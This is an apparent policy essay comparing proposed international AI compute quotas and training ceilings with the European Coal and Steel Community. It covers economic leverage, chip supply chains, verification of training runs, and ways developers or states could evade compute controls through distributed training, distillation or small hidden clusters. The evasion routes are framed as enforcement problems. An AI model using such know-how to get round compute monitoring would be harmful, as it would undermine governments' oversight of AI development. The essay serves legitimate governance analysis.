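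Scher and colleagues cite arms-control treaties of both kinds, caps and quotas, as precedents for numerical limits. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped each underground nuclear test by the United States and the Soviet Union at 150 kilotons. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 worked more like a set of quotas, giving the United States and Britain equal totals of battleship tonnage and Japan three fifths as much. The treaty fixed those shares, so no official could offer Japan another battleship in exchange for a concession. Officials overseeing a compute quota with fixed shares would likewise be unable to offer a country more compute in exchange for concessions.

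Permitting one country's training run does not reduce what other countries can have, whereas giving it a larger share of a fixed quota does. A body dividing a quota could therefore justify refusing India more chips by pointing to Brazil's needs. A body that permits training runs could not use that excuse to refuse a harmless one, so a refusal meant to extract something else would be easier to recognise. But it could also reward every government that cooperates, because it can issue any number of permits, while a body with a quota would run out of chips to allocate.

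The leverage that approvals provide therefore depends on the written conditions. If a treaty required approval whenever a developer met a published list of safety standards, the body would have little discretion. The Euratom Supply Agency, which has to justify its refusals, comes fairly close to this. The draft by Scher and colleagues gives the two inspectors much more freedom, so a government that wanted its companies' training runs approved would have a strong reason to stay on good terms with Washington and Beijing.

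### Should the body build what it bans?

Some proposals would let the body develop the AI that it forbids to everyone else. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, proposes a consortium of states that would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, or human-level AI. In *Taking control*, the same consortium would also enforce the global cap on compute. Miotti's treaty has a milder version, in which the future agency would research very powerful AI to learn how to control it.

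One argument for the exemption is that a ban without it might never end. If nobody may build advanced systems, it is hard to learn how to make them safe, and governments would have little evidence that the danger had passed. Miotti's agency could lift the ceiling once it had compelling evidence that it could build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence safely, but it would presumably need to do some of that work to get the evidence.

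The exemption might also make a ban easier to accept. A ban would require the United States to give up its lead and smaller countries to give up hope of catching up. A joint project would give each of them a stake in whatever came next and reassure them that no rival was secretly pulling ahead. Miotti's treaty commits its members to working out how to share the benefits of safe AI globally. One project is also probably easier to guard against theft than ten competing ones.

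The main objection is that advanced AI would be dangerous even if an international organisation built it. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody, including international bodies, knows how to align advanced AI, which means making it reliably pursue what humans want. They would prefer to halt development altogether, for decades if necessary, though they allow that a globally monitored project might be one of the conditions for eventually lifting the restrictions. Their disagreement with Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis is partly about timing, since the consortium would develop advanced AI while the ban on others was in force.

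The body would also judge its own work. Under Miotti's treaty, the agency that researches powerful AI would decide whether the evidence of safety was good enough to end the moratorium. Its researchers might be too optimistic about systems they had spent years building, or its managers might keep the moratorium longer than necessary because lifting it would end their monopoly. A separate panel with no stake in the project could make the decision instead, but that would not entirely remove either incentive.

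Another objection concerns concentrated power. Scher and colleagues fear that private development would leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. A consortium of states would share control more widely, but it would still put the most powerful technology in one organisation, and the host country could seize the data centre. States with little influence in the consortium might also resent a ban that applied only to them, as many resent a nuclear order that lets five countries keep their weapons.

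There is a good case for allowing research under a ban, but one institution doesn't need a monopoly on it. Scher and colleagues propose exceptions that would let approved developers run safety tests above the ceiling, monitored by the technical body. The hardwired pause, as described in Mint, similarly includes "internationally governed scientific preserves" for chips that can still train models. Under either arrangement, several institutions could work and check each other's results. Officials would have to choose which ones to admit, and with few places available, this would come closer to dividing a fixed supply than anything else in these proposals.

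The argument about sharing benefits is harder to address without a joint project. Control over those benefits is also why the exemption would matter so much for leverage. The High Authority had no coal of its own to sell, but a consortium that was the only lawful builder of advanced AI could decide who used its models, at what price and on what conditions. Unless its treaty fixed those terms in advance, it would have something to offer every member government, including those with no interest in training AI themselves.

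## How much economic power does a quota on a general-purpose input give?

A quota gives the most economic power when buyers badly need the input and have few substitutes, because the price then rises steeply and permission to buy is worth a lot. A training ceiling may give the body that runs it nothing to distribute, because developers can use their chips for other work.

Coal and compute are both general-purpose inputs, goods that many industries use in production, so limiting either one affects much of the economy. But coal mattered far more to the economies of the six member states in 1950 than compute does to the world economy now.

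### A worked example

In a hypothetical market, the demand curve for an AI chip is P = 200 − Q, where Q is the number of chips buyers purchase in a year and P is the price in dollars. The hundredth chip, for instance, is worth $100 to its buyer. Each chip costs $60 to make, and competing factories sell at that price, so buyers purchase 140 chips a year.

An international body now caps sales at 100 chips, down from 140. Buyers bid the price up to $100. The chips still cost $60 to make, so whoever holds the rights to them gains $40 on each, or $4,000 in total, which is the scarcity rent. The 40 chips no longer sold were worth between $60 and $100 to the buyers who dropped out, an average of $20 more than they cost to make, so the economy loses $800. Buyers as a whole lose $4,800, of which $4,000 goes to the rights holders.

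If buyers have good substitutes, the demand curve is flatter, for example P = 95 − Q/4. They still buy 140 chips at $60, but a price rise of only $10 makes them buy 40 fewer.

| | Few substitutes (P = 200 − Q) | Good substitutes (P = 95 − Q/4) |
|---|---|---|
| Price under a cap of 100 | $100 | $70 |
| Scarcity rent | $4,000 | $1,000 |
| Loss to the economy | $800 | $200 |
| Buyers' spending before the cap | $8,400 | $8,400 |
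| Buyers' spending under the cap | $10,000 | $7,000 |

Tightening the cap increases the rent only up to a point. In the case with few substitutes, the rent peaks at $4,900 with a cap of 70 chips and a price of $130. At 40 chips the rent is $4,000, the same as at 100 chips, but each permit is worth $100 instead of $40, and the loss to the economy has grown to $5,000. A body that wanted the most revenue would stop at 70, but one that wanted to make each permit more valuable could tighten the cap further, at a greater loss to the economy.

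The example also assumes that factories compete. A single chip maker facing the first demand curve would choose to sell only 70 chips, at $130 each, so a cap of 100 would have no effect. The real market is somewhere between competition and monopoly, since TSMC dominates the production of advanced chips. Sellers probably collect some scarcity rent already, and a cap would have an effect only if it were lower than the number of chips they choose to sell.

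### Who gets the $4,000?

If the body auctions the permits, it gets the whole rent. Each permit sells for $40, the difference between the chip's $60 price and its $100 value to the buyer. But the permits go to the highest bidders, so the body can't choose who gets the chips. It could gain influence only through how it spent the money, and member governments would probably write rules for that, as they did for the High Authority's levy.

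If the body gives the permits to states, the states get the rent. States with shares of 50, 30 and 20 chips receive $2,000, $1,200 and $800. Each government can auction its permits at home or hand them to favoured firms. The body gains bargaining power only if it can change the shares.

Permits can also go directly to firms. AI developers with free permits pay $60 for chips worth $100. If chip makers get the permits instead, they sell 100 chips at a profit of $40 each, whereas before the cap they only covered their costs. They might then support a cap even though it reduces their sales. The Commission's steel quotas in the 1980s worked this way.

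A levy like the High Authority's would capture very little of the $4,000. At 1% of the value of output, it would take $100. At 0.3%, the rate Hansard (1970) gives for that year, it would take $30.

The body's leverage also depends on whether holders can sell their permits. Suppose a developer would pay $180 for a chip that costs $60 to make. If it can buy a permit from another holder for $40, the body's refusal to give it one costs it $40. If permits can't be sold, it goes without the chip and loses $120, the difference between what the chip is worth to it and what the chip costs to make. A body that wanted leverage would therefore forbid trade in permits, although trade would put the chips where they are worth most.

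### Why some buyers cut back more than others

Whether a real market looks like the first case or the second depends partly on what buyers make with the input. The economist Alfred Marshall, in *Principles of Economics* (1890), used the example of bread. People want bread for itself, but they want flour mills and ovens only because these help to make it. The demand for a mill is therefore a derived demand, and the standard rule for it is:

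elasticity = sη + (1 − s)σ

- The elasticity is the percentage by which buyers cut their use of an input when its price rises by 1%.
- s is the input's share of the total cost of the final product.
- η (eta) is the percentage by which customers cut their purchases of the final product when its price rises by 1%.
- σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily producers can replace the input. If the input becomes 1% more expensive relative to the others, producers use σ% less of it relative to them.

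If chips make up 40% of the cost of an AI service (s = 0.4), a 1% rise in the price of chips raises the cost of the service by 0.4%. If η is 0.7, customers then buy 0.28% less of the service, and the provider needs 0.28% fewer chips. This 0.28% drop is the first term, sη, which economists call the scale effect.

The company also replaces some chips with other inputs, such as engineers who make its software more efficient. The ratio of chips to other inputs falls by σ%. Part of that change comes from using more of the other inputs, so chip use falls by only (1 − s)σ%. If chips are hard to replace (σ = 0.25), substitution reduces chip use by 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15%, and the elasticity is 0.28 + 0.15 = 0.43. If they are easy to replace (σ = 2.4), the elasticity is 0.28 + 1.44 = 1.72.

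These two cases match the two demand curves almost exactly. At $60, buyers on the steep curve cut their purchases by 0.43% for each 1% rise in price, and buyers on the flat curve cut theirs by 1.71%. The four-to-one difference in rent could therefore come entirely from how easily producers can replace the chips, even if customers valued the AI service equally in both cases.

Buyers react less to the price of an input that is a small part of their costs only if demand for the final product is more elastic (η) than substitution between inputs (σ). People often assume that a small share always has this effect, which is one of four laws of derived demand that go back to Marshall. *Factor Price Elasticity of Demand* (St John 2025) finds that the model confirms only the other three. When chips are hard to replace, cutting their share of costs from 40% to 10% lowers the elasticity of demand for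 chips from 0.43 to about 0.30. When they are easy to replace, the same cut raises it from 1.72 to 2.23, because producers can switch away from chips and customers' loyalty to the product matters less.

The economic power a quota gives also depends on the customers of the firms that buy the input. *Hicks-Marshall Conditions and Defining Antitrust Markets for Intermediate Goods* warns competition authorities against defining a market by the substitutes available to direct customers. A data centre has no alternative to chips, but it would still buy fewer of them if its own customers dropped the AI service when the price rose.

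The rule is a guide to small price changes, and a rise from $60 to $100 is large. Chirinko and Mallick (2006), in *The Elasticity of Derived Demand, Factor Substitution and Product Demand*, found that the economist John Hicks's original derivation wrongly treated cost shares as independent of σ. A hard-to-replace input takes a growing share of costs as its price rises. The rule also assumes that the prices of other inputs stay the same. If every AI developer tried to replace chips with engineers at once, engineers' pay would rise and the switch would save less money.

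The power a quota gives also depends on how long buyers have to switch to a substitute. Ships could use oil instead of coal. Oil-fuelled vessels made up 39% of the world's merchant tonnage in 1929 and 81% in 1950, according to the UN Economic Commission for Europe's *Relationship Between Coal and Black Oils in the West European Fuel Market* (1954). Only 48 of the 1,074 ships launched in 1952 burned coal. Few owners would have converted a ship because coal was expensive for one winter, but over twenty years most of them bought ships that did not need it. Steelworks had much less choice. In 1952 they used an average of 971 kilograms of coke per tonne of pig iron.

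### How big were coal and steel, and how big is compute?

In 1950 solid fuels, mostly coal, supplied about 80% of the energy used in the Six. The table uses national figures that a British minister gave Parliament (Hansard, 1975). The last row is their average, weighted by each country's energy use.

| Solid fuels as a share of energy use | 1950 | 1960 | 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 93% | 79% | 41% |
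| France | 72% | 62% | 29% |
| Italy | 34% | 20% | 9% |
| Netherlands | 80% | 51% | 11% |
| Belgium and Luxembourg | 91% | 76% | 39% |
| The Six together | 80% | 65% | 29% |

Almost every part of the economy used coal. The Council of Europe's *Situation of the Community* (1953), a report by the High Authority, shows that mines and dealers sold 224 million tonnes within the Community in 1952. Coking plants took 36%, households 11%, power stations 10% and railways 9%. Most of the rest went to other industries. At the end of September 1952, power stations had enough coal for 40 days and the steel industry had enough for ten, so stopping deliveries to a steelworks would have shut it within two weeks.

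In 1953, the High Authority's economists estimated that each 1% of economic growth raised coal use by 0.7%, while better equipment and other fuels reduced it by 0.6% a year. They forecast that annual consumption would be 45 million tonnes higher in ten years. Solid-fuel use in the six member states did rise by about that much between 1950 and 1960, but by 1970 it had fallen below its 1950 level.

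The share of coal and steel in total output is harder to establish. According to the High Authority, all industry accounted for only 35–40% of the value of production, so coal and steel must have accounted for much less. The levy allows a rough estimate of the value of their output. The Community's own record, CECA (1954), reports levy receipts of about $43 million between January 1953 and January 1954. If the rate averaged between 0.6% and 0.7% over that period, firms produced coal and steel worth about $6 billion a year.

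The Community had 155 million people. Assuming each produced about $700 a year, total output was roughly $109 billion, and coal and steel sales equaled 5% to 6% of it. A different average levy rate could easily move that figure to 4% or 7%.

AI computing is a smaller part of a much larger economy. Spending on AI chips and data centres will approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI chips. This is almost 1% of gross world product and as much as 3% of US GDP. Investment is the fairer basis for comparison because chips, unlike coal, last for years. Coal and steel firms invested about $1.1 billion in 1952, including miners' housing, which was about 1% of the Six's output on the same assumption. The two industries therefore look similar in investment relative to the size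 of their economies, although coal and steel's annual sales were several times their investment.

Chip users are also fairly varied. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier laboratories of Google and Meta together probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest runs other companies' models and the systems that choose what appears in social media feeds. Epoch AI calls these estimates more tentative than its usual data, partly because Google and Meta do not publish how they divide their chips.

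Chips last, so a refusal to supply them works much more slowly than a refusal to supply coal. A country that gets no new chips can keep using the ones it has, but at the current rate of growth it quickly falls behind. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so a country that received no new chips that year would have lost two-thirds of its share. Refusal would threaten a government that wanted to lead in AI far more than one that only wanted to keep its present services running.

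In the quota example, a cap about 29% below what buyers wanted produced a rent equal to 48% of their original spending when substitutes were scarce and 12% when they were good. Very roughly, that would be $480 billion or $120 billion a year on $1 trillion of spending. Both sums are far larger than the High Authority's income, which was roughly $40 million a year at first. Even a 1% levy would bring in $8–12 billion.

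These figures are not forecasts, because the $1 trillion includes buildings and power equipment as well as chips, and nobody has measured the demand curve over such a large cut. Epoch AI reports that hourly chip rental prices rose by about 30% in 2026 even as companies bought far more chips. This shows that demand is growing faster than supply, but not how much buyers would cut back if the price doubled.

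### Why an input can matter more than its cost

Economists often make a first estimate of an industry's importance with Hulten's theorem, which Charles Hulten published in 1978. If an industry becomes less productive, the percentage fall in the economy's output is roughly the industry's percentage loss of productivity times its sales as a share of total output. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) gives the example of a technology that accounts for a fifth of all spending. If its productivity falls by 10%, total output falls by 2%.

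By this measure, a 10% loss of productivity in coal and steel would have cost the Community's six member states a little over 0.5% of output, while the same loss in AI computing would cost the world about 0.1%. Control over coal and steel therefore seems to have given more economic power than control over AI compute would.

But the theorem describes small changes. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) extended it to larger ones, where the elasticity of substitution matters a lot. In the quota example, when chips were hard to replace, the cap cut purchases by 29% but raised buyers' spending on them from $8,400 to $10,000, so the original sales figure would understate the cost of further cuts. When chips were easy to replace, spending fell to $7,000, and the original figure would overstate that cost.

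A simple production function shows how large the difference can be. Let total output be

Y = [aX^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − a)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where X is the remaining fraction of the input, a is its original share of spending, and everything else stays the same. The table gives the fall in output when the economy loses half of the input, so X = 0.5. The first column of results uses a share of 5%, close to that of coal and steel in the Six, and the second uses 1%, close to that of AI computing today.

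| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Input with 5% of spending | Input with 1% of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (easy to replace) | 2.9% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 3.4% | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 4.8% | 1.0% |
| 0.2 (hard to replace) | 13.1% | 3.4% |
| 0 (impossible to replace) | 50% | 50% |

Multiplying the share by the size of the cut, as the theorem suggests, would give 2.5% and 0.5%. These estimates are roughly right if the input is easy to replace and far too low if it is not. Losing an input with 1% of spending and an elasticity of 0.2 does more damage than losing one with 5% and an elasticity of 2. The figures ignore the resources the economy saves by producing less of the input, so the losses under a real quota would be somewhat smaller.

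Oil in the 1970s is the best-known case. It was a modest part of world spending, but drivers, airlines and chemical plants could not do without it at short notice. Allowing for these effects almost tripled Baqaee and Farhi's estimate of the oil shocks' impact on world output. In their 2017 draft, the estimate rose from 0.7% to 2.4% of world GDP, slightly more than triple, so the exact size depends on the calibration.

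The elasticity of substitution for compute is probably low for AI developers and much higher for the rest of the economy. A bank that lost its AI models tomorrow could go back to the staff and software it relied on a few years ago, at some cost. Most coal users in 1950 had no such fallback. A steelworks, for example, could not have returned to an earlier way of making steel without coal. For now, a compute quota would probably reduce total output less than an equally severe coal quota would have done in the Six. That could change as firms reorganise their work around AI and lose the people and systems they used before.

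### Why a training ceiling is different

Under a ceiling on training compute, developers can still buy chips and use them for inference. The price of chips therefore need not rise, and the ceiling creates no valuable right that the body could sell or give away.

In the same example, suppose a ceiling makes each chip worth $20 less to its buyer because it cannot contribute to a very large training run. The demand curve falls from P = 200 − Q to P = 180 − Q. Factories still sell at $60, and buyers take 120 chips instead of 140. Buyers lose $2,600, far more than the $800 the economy lost under the cap, but there is no scarcity rent. The size of the loss depends entirely on the assumed $20, but the rent would still be zero with a different figure.

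Developers already use a large part of their compute for inference. OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between inference and research and development (R&D), which includes training, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The R&D share was larger in 2024. Anthropic appears to have spent more on R&D than on inference in 2025, about $4.1 billion against $2.7 billion, by Epoch AI's calculation from press reports. *Can AI companies become profitable*, also from Epoch AI, estimates OpenAI's inference share at nearer 40%.

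If the five largest developers all divided their compute as OpenAI did, their R&D would use less than a quarter of the world's AI compute. A ceiling on individual runs would affect only part of that. Most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs for released models, and Epoch AI finds the same pattern at other laboratories.

A developer's total compute use can rise even as its final training runs shrink, as GPT-5 probably shows. OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* estimates that developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total once experiments are included. OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. A cap on final training runs set between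 the two models' levels would have allowed GPT-5, and OpenAI would still have bought more chips.

Developers would very likely find other uses for chips that they could no longer use for large training runs. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Using more chips for inference would make AI services cheaper or faster. If the ceiling also stopped models from improving, customers might eventually lose interest, and the price of chips could fall.

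The level of the ceiling matters, though. At the end of 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips. If all of them could work on one run, they would reach the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling that Miotti and Scher's group propose in about ten minutes. A limit that low would restrict many experiments as well as final training runs, so more chips would have to be put to other uses. But a ceiling alone would still let OpenAI carry out about 150 runs of that size every day without permission.

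A ceiling could also create another kind of rent, for the owners of models that already exceed it. If the treaty let them keep using those models, they could charge more for them, because no newcomer could lawfully train a competitor of the same size. The body would share in the extra income only if it could decide which models stayed in use or grant exemptions to train new ones.

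## Is compute easier to police than coal and steel, and harder to replace?

New AI chips would be much easier to police than coal or steel, because only a few firms can make them. Chips already in use are harder to track, and checking what their owners do with them is harder still. Compute also looks harder to replace than coal was, at least for anyone who wants to lead in AI. But better algorithms keep making a fixed limit on training compute less effective, and a body that tried to keep up with them would need ever wider powers.

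### From design to finished chip

Making an AI chip takes five main steps. A designer such as Nvidia lays out the circuits, which in the H100 contain 80 billion tiny switches called transistors. Lithography machines use light to print the circuits onto silicon, and the finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light. A factory called a foundry builds up the chip layer by layer. Other factories make high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it in use. Packaging then joins the processor and the memory into one unit.

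| Step | Main firms |
|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, and large technology companies that design chips for their own use |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands), the only maker |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) 72.5%, Samsung (South Korea) 5.9%, SMIC (China) 5.4% |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix (South Korea) 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron (United States) 18% |
| Packaging | TSMC, with no rival of comparable scale |

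The fabrication shares come from TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026), and the memory shares, which are rounded, come from Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). Both are for the second quarter of 2026. The fabrication shares include all chips that foundries make for other companies, such as phone chips, so they understate TSMC's share of advanced AI chips. In memory, SK Hynix's share fell from 64% to 50% in a year while Samsung's more than doubled, but no fourth firm entered the market.

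Many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three manufacturers, according to Belfield (2024) in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. By comparison, the goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls, which have both civilian and nuclear weapons uses, each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Belfield thinks a registry of advanced AI chips could start with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Inspectors could also ignore nearly all chips, since only about one in 400,000 chips made is among the most advanced AI chips.

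The High Authority had far more firms to watch than a compute body would. About a thousand firms paid its levy, and it could not make the steel firms keep to their published prices. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make chips of the 14-nanometre generation or better in 2023, so a compute body could keep a resident inspector in each one.

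Coal was easier to police than chips in one respect, because burning uses it up. The High Authority only needed to know what the mines were producing and selling at the time. Chips work for years, so a compute body would also have to find those sold before it existed.

### Finding the chips

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the policing of compute into tracking new chips, finding existing ones and making sure that monitored data centres follow the rules. They expect the search for existing chips to fail first as the amount of compute needed for a violation falls. The eight proposals they reviewed focus more on data centres that inspectors already know about.

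Tracking new chips is the easiest task. Each chip would get a number, and the body would follow it from the factory through packaging to a declared data centre. If a factory refused to take part, governments could stop its production or cut off its supply of machines. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is technically possible today, but they don't consider law, commerce or sovereignty.

Existing chips are harder to trace. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips (78%) to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

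Knowing who owns a chip also does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that hold about 15% of the chips, although it looked only for very large sites. Satellite images can reliably show data centres with at least 10,000 H100s, which use about 10 megawatts and need conspicuous cooling equipment. Smaller ones look much like other commercial buildings. That size threshold comes from a single analysis of public images, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

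A facility with 1,000 H100s would therefore probably not stand out from the air, yet it could reach a training ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than 12 days. A regulator could not enforce a ceiling that low with satellites alone. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips instead of relying on finding secret data centres.

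The simplest way to track chips is to send inspectors to declared data centres, where they could count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left. Scher and Thiergart think this could begin immediately if governments allowed it, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also rates inspections as ready to use. Inspections take a lot of labour, and states may not admit foreigners to military data centres. But the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep mistrust.

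A chip could also help prove its own location. A server sends it a coded question and times the reply. A signal can travel at most 3,000 kilometres in 10 milliseconds, so if the reply arrives in that time, the chip is at most half that distance, or 1,500 kilometres, away. Replies to several servers narrow the area further. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The method depends on the chip keeping its secret key safe, and current chips may not be secure enough against a determined government.

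### Telling training from inference

A quota on chips only requires inspectors to know how many chips each state has, but a training ceiling also requires them to know what the chips are used for. The same chip can be used to train a model or to answer customers' questions.

Training a large model and answering questions with it look different from outside. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange updates to the model, so their connections stay busy and they draw a lot of power for weeks. A small group of chips can answer a question on its own, and little more than text goes in and out.

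Software can recognise these patterns. Classifiers have picked out AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. But nobody has systematically tested them on operators trying to mislead them. Even with honest operators, a classifier that misjudged 5% of 10,000 workloads a day would give inspectors 500 errors a day to sort out.

Inspectors could instead make large training runs impractical by limiting the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and slow links to the outside. The slow links could carry questions and answers, but not the updates that a large training run needs. They think this would take only minor changes to existing technology, and physical access to the data centre.

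Another approach is to account for the chips' time. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. At full speed, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 278,000 chip-hours, or 3.9% of the total. If inspectors can verify what the chips did for more than 96.1% of those hours, the remaining hours are too few to hide a banned run. If the ceiling falls to 10²³ FLOP, they have to verify more than 99.6%. They would also have to add up the unexplained hours across sites.

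Inspectors could verify a declared job by rerunning part of it and comparing the results. They would need a data centre that both sides trust, because the job contains the developer's code and data. An AI developer would be at least as worried about its secrets as the steelmaker Rumi was. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests that rival governments could build neutral data centres together. If no other check satisfied them, the governments could switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm it, but would lose the benefits of using AI.

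The reviews of these methods give a mixed picture. The table draws mainly on *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which rates 20 mechanisms.

| Task | Works today | Does not work yet |
|---|---|---|
| Find chips | Inspections, trade records, power records for large sites | Secure location checks by the chips themselves |
| Measure compute used | Billing records of cloud companies | Tamper-resistant meters on chips |
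| Tell training from inference | Classifiers, if the operator cooperates | Classifiers that withstand deception, and mathematical proof of what a chip computed |
| Stop a violation | Closing cloud accounts, export controls, cutting power | Off-switches inside chips |

The tools that rival states most need are the least developed. Chip makers would need 18 months to four years to develop the advanced mechanisms, and it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use, for a total of five and a half to eight years. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found that the most optimistic experts thought such hardware would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to develop, while the most pessimistic thought it was impossible.

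Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful because physical access can often replace missing technology. This makes a chip quota easier to start with than a training ceiling. Inspectors already know how to count equipment and check sales records, but to enforce a ceiling, governments would have to give inspectors much deeper access to their companies' work.

### How fast does a fixed ceiling loosen?

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 each year. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives estimates of that factor ranging from 3 to 60.

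If the factor is g, then after t years a fixed ceiling allows as much as a ceiling gᵗ times higher allowed at the start. The table applies this to a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. The middle row uses a round number between the two estimates.

| Yearly gain | After one year | After two years | After three years | Time until it equals 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 × 10²⁴ | 9 × 10²⁴ | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 4.2 years |
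| 10 times | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁷ | 2 years |
| 60 times | 6 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 1.1 years |

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train by Belfield's figure. Three and a half years of efficiency gains at the lowest rate would cut that by a factor of 47, to about 4 × 10²³ FLOP. A ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore already allow a developer to train a model as capable as GPT-4.

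The highest rate probably could not last. After three years at that rate, a run at the ceiling would achieve as much as a run of 2.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP does now. Belfield thought a run of roughly that size might be possible by 2030, in a data centre using as much power as a city of a million people. Developers also need compute for the experiments that lead to better algorithms, so a strict limit might slow those gains.

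Better algorithms weaken a ceiling on compute much more than they weaken demand for chips. A shipowner who switched from coal to oil no longer needed coal, but a developer with a better algorithm still needs chips to run it. Suppose one developer has 100,000 chips and a rival has 50,000. If both become three times as efficient, the first still has twice the computing power, and the rival has as much reason as before to want another 50,000 chips.

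A government that only wants a model of a fixed capability would need fewer chips each year. If training a good medical model takes 10,000 chips today, it would take about 3,300 next year at the lowest rate of progress, and about 370 after three years. The body would lose its leverage over that government fairly quickly, but a government that wanted the best model in the world would still depend on it.

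### Other substitutes for training compute

A developer can also train a small model on the answers of a larger one, a method called distillation. The small model gains much of the large one's ability for far less compute. But somebody has to train the large model first, so distillation mainly helps developers who are catching up. Under a compute ceiling, it would make access to existing large models more valuable. If a developer has published the numbers that make up a large model, anybody can use it, and a treaty cannot recall the copies.

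Developers can get around a training ceiling without breaking it by using more inference, but this does not get them around a chip quota, because inference also runs on chips. Barnett points out that a model that needs a great deal of inference to become dangerous might become so only in large data centres that inspectors already monitor.

Developers can also spread one training run over many sites. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a while, and the sites then combine their results over the internet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, at sites on different continents. Researchers don't yet know whether the method can keep up with the largest runs.

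Training across many sites doesn't reduce the compute a developer needs. Ten sites with 1,000 chips each still have 10,000 chips, so a quota that counted every chip would limit them as before. A ceiling would be harder to enforce, because inspectors would have to recognise ten small jobs as one large one. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or lowering the number of chips they may have. Either measure would extend controls to smaller owners.

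The political scientist Milton Mueller argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so governing it would require control of computing in general, which he regards as unrealistic at best. This is a strong objection to policing every computer, but it is less convincing against a quota on the newest AI chips, as long as only a few factories make them and developers badly want them.

### New chip makers

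Another supplier would weaken a quota most directly, as American coal weakened the High Authority's power to share out Ruhr coal. China is the most likely source. SMIC's revenue grew by 20% in the second quarter of 2026, but TrendForce attributes this largely to parts for personal computers and to the supporting chips around AI processors. The Chinese firm CXMT raised its share of the world market for DRAM, computers' ordinary working memory, from 4% to 10% in a year, but Counterpoint Research lists no Chinese firm among the makers of high-bandwidth memory.

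Experts disagree about how far behind China is in chipmaking. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites one assessment that Chinese manufacturing is generations behind in key areas such as extreme ultraviolet lithography, and another that Chinese chips are approaching recent Western designs. Both could be right, since a country may design a good chip long before it can make millions of them cheaply. In 2024, Belfield thought a fully Chinese supply chain was years or even decades away. Barnett adds that new ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature.

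A body that refused chips to a country would give it a reason to build its own industry. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a game-theoretic model in which very strict export controls backfire by speeding up innovation in the rival country. The power to withhold chips is strongest when the body rarely uses it, because a country that has been refused once will probably start building factories even if the body later relents.

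It is at least difficult to prepare for a refusal of compute by stockpiling chips. European utilities can run on their uranium stocks for years, but Belfield points out that a generation of AI chips is out of date within years or even months.

### Could governments lose the ability to restrain AI?

Barnett argues that governments may lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to restrain it. He uses the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues as his model of restraint. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he works, published that draft.

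The argument depends on the difference between training a model and running it. Training an advanced model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run a copy of it. Until someone trains a dangerous model, governments can concentrate on the large data centres. After that, they would have to watch every small cluster that could run it. Ordering the developer to delete the model would not solve this, because the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and nobody has a reliable way to prove to a rival government that no copy remains.

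Barnett lists fifteen developments that could make restraint harder. He considers five almost impossible to reverse, including progress in algorithms and the release of a dangerous model, and six difficult to reverse, such as the spread of chips to places where nobody tracks them. He thinks governments could reverse the other four, which include refusing to accept international inspections. He also warns that there may be no clear sign when it becomes too late, because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and nobody knows before a model is trained what it will be able to do.

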